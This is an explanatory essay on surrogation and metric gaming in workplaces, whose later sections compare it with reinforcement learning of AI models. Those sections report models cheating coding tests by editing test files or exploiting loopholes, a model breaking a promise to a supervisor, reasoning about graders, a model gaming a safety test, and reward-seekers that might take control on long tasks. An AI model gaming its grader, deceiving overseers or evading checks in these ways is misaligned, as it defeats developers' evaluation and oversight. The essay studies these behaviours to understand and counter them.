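If the manager finds a way to measure difficult repairs too, and pays for √a + √b itself, a gamer moves to the even split at once, even if he has never cared whether anyone's computer works. The technician who values the old ticket count, though it no longer earns him anything, moves far only if the new bonus outweighs his attachment to it. If he values the bonus for one unit of the new measure as much as an hour of closing easy tickets, he will still spend 9.8 hours on easy tickets. A bonus ten times as large would be expensive, but it would bring him down to seven hours and raise the value of his shift to 4.38.

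Gamers are therefore easier to manage if their managers are good at designing metrics, but they will follow a manager who designs bad ones just as readily. When a new boss replaces a decent measure with a silly one, employees attached to the old measure will resist the longest.

Another advantage of the invented measure is that nobody can cheat it. With a real one, a gamer might go from picking easy tickets to recording difficult faults as repaired when they weren't. A technician who sincerely but wrongly believed that ticket counts measured good service might change without a bonus if his manager introduced him to some of the people who had been waiting for weeks.

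### Executives who want surrogation

Managers who trust their metrics may want their staff to focus only on those metrics. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020), in *Synthesizing enterprise data to strategically align performance*, interviewed 27 managers, from middle managers to executives, about digital dashboards, which show staff their company's main figures. They concluded that executives deliberately design dashboards to produce surrogation.

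Reinking (2013), *The Diffusion Of Digital Dashboards*, a dissertation that draws on interviews with 27 managers, quotes a manager at a multinational financial institution who doubted that an office clerk in Japan would "really give a damn about some corporate strategy" from New York. In the manager's view, the clerk only had to make sure that each trade ticket was correct before she typed it in. If she did, costs would fall and the firm could undercut its competitor, which was the strategy. In another example, banks want credit quality but find it hard to define. Executives can tell a lending manager to check a borrower's cash flow, the owner's credit score and how many times over the company's earnings would cover its interest. Reinking argues that the lending manager then doesn't need to understand credit quality itself.

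However, this isn't quite surrogation, because a clerk who has never heard of the strategy can't have lost sight of it. The same manager expected her to check the tickets because mistakes would lower her own figures, which sounds more like an incentive than a sincere belief. These executives seem to want reliable delegation. Few would object to a clerk who understood the strategy, as long as she checked the tickets.

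The evidence that deliberate surrogation works consists mainly of managers' opinions. *Synthesizing Enterprise Data Through Digital Dashboards to Strategically Align Performance* (Reinking, Arnold and Sutton, 2020) reports a survey of 323 middle and upper-level managers who had used dashboards. These managers thought dashboards with tailored figures improved their own performance and their organisation's. But a manager who has confused the figures with the strategy is a poor judge of this, because he will think the organisation is doing well whenever the figures are good.

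*Information, Incentives, and Attention*, by Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, provides stronger evidence that attention to a single number can help. In a field experiment at a large retail chain, the researchers varied whether store managers received information about a profit metric and whether their pay depended on it. Providing the information and tying pay to the metric each raised profits significantly, and the researchers found no sign that either made the other more effective. Profit is close to what a shop's owners want, so the managers could concentrate on it without neglecting much that the owners cared about. They may have done so without coming to value the metric for its own sake.

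The four-hour target probably saved lives, so nurses who believed in it may have helped. Choi and colleagues, whom Reinking quotes, thought that surrogation might do no harm among low-level employees who make no strategic decisions. Reinking thinks that surrogation among more senior managers can also benefit companies. But rank probably matters less than how much of the job the metric leaves out. An emergency nurse may be junior to a lending manager, but she has to decide what to do with the man who has chest pain, while the clerk with the trade tickets has no such decision to make.

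### Audits, explanations and rules

Auditing records mainly deters people from falsifying them, and crime recording in England and Wales got worse after the audits ended. The teacher who drilled her pupils for the test would easily pass an audit of her results, and her head teacher might then trust those results even more.

To find operational distortion, someone has to examine the work itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully as well. A hospital could ask a senior doctor to review fifty patients whom nurses had moved to a ward just before the four-hour mark. The doctor could identify the needless moves without knowing why the nurses had made them. Nurses who feared criticism would have a reason to stop, and those who had mistaken speed for good care might learn something. A nurse who wanted short stays for their own sake might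 stop only if ordered to. The review would cost more than checking a column of departure times because it would take up a senior doctor's time.

Letting employees explain their decisions may be cheaper, and it worked for the chess players whose boss read their explanations. But a technician can write a plausible excuse for avoiding a hard ticket. The evidence that this remedy reduces surrogation comes from the laboratory, apart from the help desk's own account of its daily reports.

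Rules can restrain both gamers and sincere adopters. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive, and restrictions can replace a bonus when performance is hard to measure. A help desk could require technicians to take tickets in the order they arrive. Both groups would then get their share of difficult faults, although they could still rush them.

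Under the model, it is also better to give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. One technician could handle only easy tickets and earn a bonus, while a colleague on a fixed salary dealt with the difficult faults. The first technician would then have no other important work to neglect, but couldn't help when difficult faults piled up. The work can't be divided this way in an emergency department, because the nurse who decides whether a patient should leave has to consider speed and safety together. Holmström and Milgrom argued for these arrangements mathematically and did not test whether they change what employees want or believe.

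### Weaker bonuses and more metrics

Reducing a bonus is the most direct remedy for gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that if employees can waste time manipulating a measure, the employer should weigh that waste against the real work the bonus encourages. The best bonus may then be small.

The main drawback of cutting bonuses is lost effort. Akinyele cites a 2004 study by Bruce Shearer, who found that workers produced about 20% more under piece rates than on a fixed wage. The workers planted trees, and the number of trees planted reflects most of what the employer wants, provided someone checks that they are planted properly. An employer would lose less by cutting the help desk's bonus, since much of the extra effort there goes into the wrong tickets.

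Ending a bonus does less to reduce sincere adoption, which may not need a reward at all. William Tayler, the accounting researcher, told Voyles that he gets excited when one of his children comes home with straight As, though the classes may have been too easy and a child with Bs may be learning more. A smaller bonus could still prevent some later sincere adoption if gaming sometimes turns into belief, as it seemed to among the chess players.

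Hospitals and general practices have tried ending payments, so this remedy has a longer record outside the laboratory than most. But researchers measured what staff did or recorded, and could only guess at what the staff believed. The experiments that measured surrogation directly all used artificial tasks.

Adding metrics may reduce both surrogation and gaming. Choi and colleagues found less surrogation in the laboratory when pay depended on several measures of a strategy than when it depended on one. A new metric reduces gaming only if it covers work that people have been neglecting. If the help desk also paid technicians for answering the phone quickly, they would leave the difficult faults waiting just as long.

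Each new measure costs money to collect and may conflict with the others. Akinyele also cites an experiment by Kachelmeier and colleagues (2008), in which pay for quantity increased quantity and pay for creativity increased average creativity, but pay for both did not necessarily make people more productive. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies from the medical-devices industry, where managers had to reconcile competing demands for low costs, quality and good service. It reports that the values, rituals and stories surrounding a company's metrics can strongly influence what managers choose. Both cases come from real companies, but two cases can't show how much such framing reduces either gaming or surrogation.

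### Letting managers choose the strategy

Choi and colleagues found in 2013 that managers who help choose a strategy are less likely to confuse it with its measures. They had predicted this, but were surprised that deliberating about the strategy, a large part of choosing one, did not reduce surrogation by itself.

This fits poorly with the theory that people surrogate because they don't think hard enough. In the brain-imaging study, people who took longer to respond surrogated less, and someone who deliberates about a strategy has presumably thought about it. Perhaps thinking helps only when a manager is making a decision that involves the measure, and the effect of earlier deliberation has worn off by then. Or perhaps choosing a strategy makes a manager want it to succeed. A hotel manager who personally chose to compete on service may be less easily satisfied by a high survey score if her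 guests still look miserable. In that case the remedy would work by making her care more about the purpose, whether or not she understood the score better.

Choi and colleagues suggest that taking part in choosing a strategy is both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. It can't be necessary in general, because paying managers on several measures also reduced surrogation in the same researchers' earlier experiments. But it may be necessary when an organisation tries to reduce surrogation by involving managers in strategy. If so, consulting staff about a plan the board has already settled would do little to reduce it.

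The remedy is also hard to offer to many people. Ministers set the four-hour target for the whole of England, and even if staff had voted on it, a nurse with one vote among thousands might not have felt that she had chosen it. Choosing a strategy also doesn't remove the reason to game its measures. A manager whose bonus depends on the measures could pick the strategy whose measures were easiest to raise. The evidence for this remedy comes only from laboratory experiments, where participants don't have to persuade a board or live with their choice for years.

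### Metrics that managers can adjust

Managers might choose how to measure a strategy instead of choosing the strategy itself. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, accounting researchers Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang tested this with decisions about investing in new products. Their four experimental conditions paired a flexible or inflexible measurement system with a more or less changeable business environment. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more changeable and choosing one investment meant giving up the benefits of another.

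They explained the idea to UNSW BusinessThink with the example of a car company that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. Its managers may start adding gadgets just to raise the count. If they can change the measures, and they notice that customers now care more about after-sales service, they can add a measure of innovation in that service. The researchers think that inviting managers to consider whether a measure is still suitable reminds them that it only represents the strategy. This would explain why flexibility helped in a changeable environment, since managers in a stable one have little reason to reconsider their measures.

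Some of the executives Reinking interviewed would disagree. One said that flexibility "actually causes more problems", and others let only the executive team choose the figures. Reinking also surveyed 391 managers. Among those whose dashboards showed measures linked to strategy, managers with less flexible dashboards reported better conditions for making decisions.

The two sets of results may both be right, because they concern different work. The bank would gain nothing if its clerk replaced the accuracy of trade tickets with a measure she found more meaningful, but a manager developing a new car has to notice things that nobody thought of measuring. Reinking's survey also relied on managers' opinions of their own decisions, while the experimenters could observe the decisions. But the experiment did not test what happens to a company when every department rewrites its measures and the head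 office can no longer compare them.

Adjustable metrics also make gaming easier. A technician whose bonus depends on a measure he can rewrite will eventually make it easier to meet. His manager could require her approval for every change, but that would take up her time and discourage him from suggesting any. She could instead let him adjust only the measures that don't affect his pay, since he would gain little by making those easier.

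## Do AI systems adopt proxies in the same way?

A developer who wants an AI model to write good software has much the same problem as the help-desk manager. She can't check everything the model writes, so she scores it by something a computer can check, usually whether its programs pass tests. The model may then learn to pass the tests without writing programs that work. Recent experiments give fairly good evidence that some models behave like gamers, adjusting to whatever they believe earns a high score. Other models have picked up goals that were only correlated with a high score, which is closer to sincere adoption.

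During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program called the grader gives each attempt a score, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Before this stage, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. It has therefore already learned a good deal about exams, graders and cheating when reinforcement learning begins.

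### Three aims for a coding model

Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists, and the grader runs ten tests on it. One model aims to write working software, another to pass tests, and a third to do whatever its grader rewards. They correspond, respectively, to the employee who serves the purpose, the sincere adopter and the gamer. If the tests are sound and the grader bases its reward on them, all three may write the same program. The table shows how we would expect each model to behave when something changes and the model knows it.

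| What changes | Aims at working software | Aims at passing tests | Aims at what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is wrong | Writes a correct program and fails that test | Passes the wrong test | Passes the wrong test |
| The grader ignores the tests and rewards short programs | Writes a correct program | Still passes the tests | Writes a short program |
| Nobody is grading | Writes a correct program | Still passes the tests | Hard to predict |

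The model that aims at passing tests has learned a proxy goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a simple case in 2022. Their agent played a video game in which it earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and it didn't need to represent reward at all to do so.

Words such as "aim" and "believe" are shorthand when they describe a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a motivation as a way of predicting what a model will do, and doesn't claim that anything inside the model resembles a human motive. Real models may combine several aims, or have one aim in coding and another in conversation.

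The gamer has the least exact counterpart among AI systems, because a nurse games a metric for a bonus she can spend on other things, but a model can't spend its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes models that seek reward instrumentally from those that seek it terminally. An instrumental reward-seeker pleases its grader to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights, so it is a gamer in the ordinary sense. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, which makes it more like Mill's miser. It has also sincerely adopted a metric, but that metric is the reward, not the number of tests passed.

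### Why cheating doesn't reveal the aim

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model can do this out of habit, without intending to game the scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same researchers' work, gives the example of a model that always adds an instruction to skip the difficult tests. If that instruction often came before a high score in training, the algorithm will have strengthened the habit of adding it, whether or not the model ever considered why it worked. A model that does seek reward might never cheat if its grader is careful.

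AI models can learn different bad habits from different graders. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models against two reward models, AI systems that stand in for human judges. Neither reward model checked facts. One gave high scores for confident detail, and in 97% to 100% of the researchers' probes, models trained on it invented details about things that don't exist. The other gave high scores for a show of diligence, and models trained on it deflected factual questions in 67% to 98% of probes. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not reflect any real improvement in quality.

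Wang and colleagues also used the bunching method that economists had applied to the four-hour target. They found a first sign that models learn to stay just below the threshold that would trigger an audit. As with the nurses, the bunching doesn't show why this happens. A model may have inferred where the threshold is, or it may only have kept the behaviors that weren't penalized.

A model's written reasoning can help show whether it is acting for the sake of a grader. When a user asked one late version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned about the grader, and answered 4. But a model can mention a grader without acting for its sake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models whose training rewarded misbehaviour, uses a second AI system to record separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader,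 whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test.

A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. In training episodes of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled cases, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. Such awareness doesn't by itself mean that the model is aiming for a good grade, just as a nurse can know that her manager is measuring her work and still do it honestly.

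### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward usually shapes a model without becoming the model's goal. For example, someone might train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. The robot processes information about rubbish and bins as it works, so the reward strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and pick it up. Information about the button plays no part in its success, so the reward doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek button presses. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, and doing so would eventually train it to seek button presses instead of collecting rubbish.

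Turner argues that training a model for high reward need not make it want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours a robot that seeks red things as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their main goal.

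Turner sets a demanding test for a "reward optimizer", which must reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He was also thinking mainly of systems that start reinforcement learning with no idea of what reward is, and wrote that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model.

By 2025, language models were cheating on tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied in December that in almost all the reported cases, the model had found an unintended way to satisfy the tests, such as writing the expected answers into its program, but hadn't tried to control the reward itself. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic had tried to lead a model step by step towards altering its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner also warned against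 reading too much into a model's remark that something will earn "higher reward", since the model may be using the word loosely or imitating what people have written about AI.

He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins and may already have thoughts about it that training could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimizer that interferes with its own reward.

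Mallen and Shlegeris make the main argument on the other side: reward-seeking works on almost every task. Suppose a developer uses 50 kinds of coding task, each with its own grader. A trick that fools one grader earns reward on only one kind of task, so training strengthens it only there. A model that works out what the current grader checks can do well on all 50 kinds, and on new ones. Training should therefore strengthen this general strategy more often, much as language models come to rely on general patterns instead of memorising each text. They accept that the argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of grader, because a few narrow motives could then earn just as much reward.

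They also suggest how a model could come to treat a means as an end. A model that seeks reward from its grader only to serve a distant goal may never have to act on that goal in training. The goal could then fade, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake. Unlike Mill's miser, the model would do this because it had lost its other goals.

Experiments on how far cheating spreads have produced results between the two positions. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, trained models on four games with hidden loopholes. It reports that the exploits carried over to other tasks "in structured but limited ways". Fixed habits tied to one game would not have carried over at all, while the exploits of a model that sought reward everywhere should have carried over more widely.

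### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a more direct test. They faced the same difficulty as an observer of the two nurses, who behave identically as long as improving the metric also earns the bonus. To get around this, they changed what a model believed its grader wanted.

The researchers trained the model on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, which described the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents covered only what people and graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't just imitate an example. Telling the model the grader's preferences directly would not have been reliable. A capable model may recognise such a statement as a test, and in one case a model reasoned that it should side with users because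 graders would reward that.

They first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, which failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style would often infer that users liked it too, so adopting the style could have been a way to serve users. The researchers then set the grader against someone else, in three steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature, such as double quotation marks in code, and the developer prefers the opposite.
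2. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, and compare how often each uses the feature.

The difference is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it and the developer doesn't − rate of the feature when the developer prefers it and the grader doesn't.

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

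The researchers applied this to four saved versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run trained the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The features were stylistic, such as the choice of quotation marks and two ways of building a list. The grader's opponents were the developer, users and an invented European law. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each version to cover every combination.

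Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late versions, whichever party the grader was set against. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users against the law, so later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone. The rise was less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

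These comparisons measure the gap in log-odds instead of percentage points because a feature that a model already uses nearly all the time has little room to become more common. The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as one from 90% to 96%.

They then tested honesty instead of style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its coding assignment. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

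| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader wanted finished tasks barely changed that rate, but learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model mostly honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. In a second task, where the model had a reason to falsify reports to regulators, what it learned about the grader again made little difference in the early version and a large difference in the late one.

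To check the method on models whose aims they already knew, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model had. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, not to the method, which is plausible but also favours their method.

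A second check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding them for passing coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one of the style features, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had internalised its training less. The fictional documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one trick.

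This is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like gaming, but it comes from a single run of one model without safety training, on mostly short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to persuade it. The result doesn't refute Turner, because the late version of o3 chose actions the grader would reward but didn't try to take control of its reward.

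Newer models show related signs. Anthropic tried to suppress the internal activity linked to grader awareness, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*. The model then earned less reward in its training tasks, but the changes were mostly to style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour.

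### What a model learns before it cheats

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked a coding model as it went from writing honest programs to cheating regularly. They rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, and checked its work against a complete set that did not affect the reward. One loophole let the model return an object that counted as equal to anything a test compared it with, so the model could pass a sorting test without sorting anything.

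The model learned the three skills it needed for cheating at different points in training. By about step 27, it could often judge whether a program really solved the problem. By step 47, it could often predict what the incomplete tests would accept, and by step 103 it could explain how to exploit them. Sustained cheating, in at least a quarter of its answers, began only around step 164. A model that scored highly on all three skills was likely to cheat soon, even if it had rarely cheated so far.

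Its explanations also changed. When shown a fixed set of cheating programs at step 40, it described 82% of them as correct solutions. By step 200 it described only 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. The model moved from something like surrogation to distinguishing the tests from the task. Bentley's chess players seem to have moved the other way, from gaming the measure to believing in it.

At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40% of its answers, the researchers changed the reward without telling it. If they closed two of the three loopholes, the model used the third. If they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. When they restored the old reward after 80 steps, the model was cheating regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Its ability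 to explain the loopholes faded only when the researchers gave rewards at random.

However, a model can have this ability without aiming to cheat, just as a payroll clerk who can explain how to fake a timesheet may never have faked one. Beigi and colleagues say that a model can use the ability honestly or dishonestly. They found that suppressing the related internal activity cut cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected general coding skill, so the knowledge seems to help cause the cheating. But the intervention also reduced some honest work and increased ordinary failures.

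### When the reward itself confuses means and ends

The confusion can also lie in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out, using an example with only three states. Here is a software version with invented numbers.

A model spends an average of 98 days waiting for an order, which is worth nothing either way. It then spends one day testing the software, at a cost of 1, and one day delivering it, for a gain of 100. Then the wait begins again. If the model keeps going round this cycle, its average daily value is

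(100 − 1) / 100 = 0.99.

Now suppose that the developer, knowing that testing leads to delivery, gives the model a reward of 5 for each day of testing. A model that delivers the software earns an average reward of

(100 + 5) / 100 = 1.05

per day. One that reaches the testing stage and stays there for ever earns 5 a day. The reward therefore favours endless testing, which delivers nothing and has a true value of −1 a day, the worst result possible.

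The reward for testing was only a twentieth of the reward for delivery, but it did so much harm because the model could collect it every day, while deliveries were rare. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst result if the final goal is valuable enough and the wait for it is long enough. They expect similar trouble in real settings where good outcomes are necessarily rare but steps towards them can be frequent, though they haven't proved this beyond the example.

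Developers can make this mistake when they let an algorithm infer the reward from people's choices, as many do, because people choose things for their consequences. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, but she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. The researchers show that a standard method makes this error when people compare single steps and judge them by their likely consequences.

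In this case, the model may have no mistaken goal of its own. It resembles an employee who does what his manager pays him to do, but whose manager has mistaken the metric for the goal. Surrogation by whoever designs the reward can therefore do as much damage as anything the model learns by itself.

### How far the comparison with employees holds

Employees bring values to their jobs, and Nguyen's idea of value capture depends on this. The emergency nurse cared about patients before she had heard of the four-hour target, so the target can displace that concern. A coding model that aims at passing tests may never have aimed at anything better, and the agent that ran to the right never had collecting coins as its goal. The comparison with employees works better when developers have already trained a model to have a particular character, as with the models in *It's Just a Small Weapon*.

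Employees usually know how their pay works and can read the terms of a bonus, but a model has to infer from clues whether anyone is grading it and what they reward, and it may be wrong. The model's reward is also less like a wage than like instruction, because it changes the model itself. A nurse can take her bonus and remain the same person, at least for a while.

A nurse can also quit, as some who hated the target may have done. A model can't quit, but training selects among its tendencies in a similar way, strengthening those that score well and weakening the rest.

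Ending a reward during training is a poor test of a model's motives, because further training can change those motives. A hospital can cancel a bonus and watch what nurses do next, since the cancellation doesn't directly change what they want. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, training continued and began to favour honest programs. Cheating could have fallen because the model detected the change and adapted, or because training weakened a habit it had earlier reinforced. Stopping all training and changing only what the model believes about its grader would be closer to cancelling the bonus.

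Højmark and colleagues came close to doing that, in an experiment that complements Bentley's. Bentley removed the boss, and some of the players' bias remained, which pure gaming can't explain. When Højmark and colleagues reversed what the grader seemed to reward, the late version of o3 largely followed the change, which a fixed habit or an attachment to finished tasks can't explain. Each design is good at detecting one motive but leaves others hard to tell apart. A chess player who returned to his original bets might have been gaming, or might never have cared about the boss. A model with no grader gap might aim at working software, at passing tests or at nothing in particular.

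The AI researchers had the great advantage of being able to give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs, while Bentley could only compare different players, or the same player at different times. But his players needed no preparation for the last phase, whereas the models had to be trained on some 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction. That training could have changed the models in other ways. The researchers saw no sign of important changes, but they did not check broadly.

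Neither experiment can show what anyone wants for its own sake. The players' remaining bias could just be habit. The grader gap would be the same whether the late version of o3 sought approval as an end or as a means to something else.

### Which kind of model is more dangerous?

Developers have more influence over a reward-seeker, just as managers can steer an employee who games metrics by changing his pay. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that such a model would probably reveal itself at first. Developers could honestly offer it control of its own reward in a sealed-off setting, and a model that cared only about its current reward should accept, even if developers would then refuse to release the model. It would also be a fairly trustworthy monitor. If its job was to report misbehaviour by another copy of itself, it would have little reason to sacrifice its own score to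 protect the copy.

These advantages last only as long as the grader can recognise bad work. If the grader is flawed, a reward-seeker pursues what looks right to the grader. Nobody knows for sure what it would do without a grader, though it might behave as if it were still in training. Redwood Research also points out that the danger grows with the length of the task. A model rewarded after an hour has little time to seize power, but one that treats months of work as a single task might find that taking control is the surest way to a high score.

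Unlike a reward-seeker, a model with a learned proxy goal pursues that goal whether or not anyone is watching, so developers can look for it by building cases in which the proxy and the purpose conflict. Langosco's agent would run past a coin in the middle of the level even with researchers watching, and they could then add such levels to its training. The same remedy may fail with a reward-seeker, because the model can work out what each new case is meant to reward and behave well there, in which case good results on a safety test would mainly show that it had understood the test.

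In organisations, an employee who sincerely adopts a bad metric is usually harder to change than one who games it. This is partly reversed in AI systems, because a developer can retrain a model in a way that a manager can't retrain an employee's desires. But a model may have many learned proxy goals, and some could lead to disaster in circumstances that nobody thought to test. Redwood Research suspects that these goals are less dangerous than reward-seeking because they are less ambitious and depend more on familiar conditions, but this is not an experimental finding.

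Training against reward-seeking also risks removing the models that accept an honest offer of reward and leaving those that have learned to distrust such offers, or that give up reward now to keep their influence later. The results of Beigi and colleagues are a mild warning, since the better reward almost stopped the cheating but left the model able to resume it quickly.

The most dangerous case is a model that seeks reward only to reach a goal of its own, because it would stop cooperating once it no longer needed its grader. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that care about doing well in training "notably safer" than such schemers. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders and Alex think reinforcement learning is more likely to produce the safer kind, though they don't consider this obvious. The grader gap can't settle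 the question, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards for as long as the grader has power over them.
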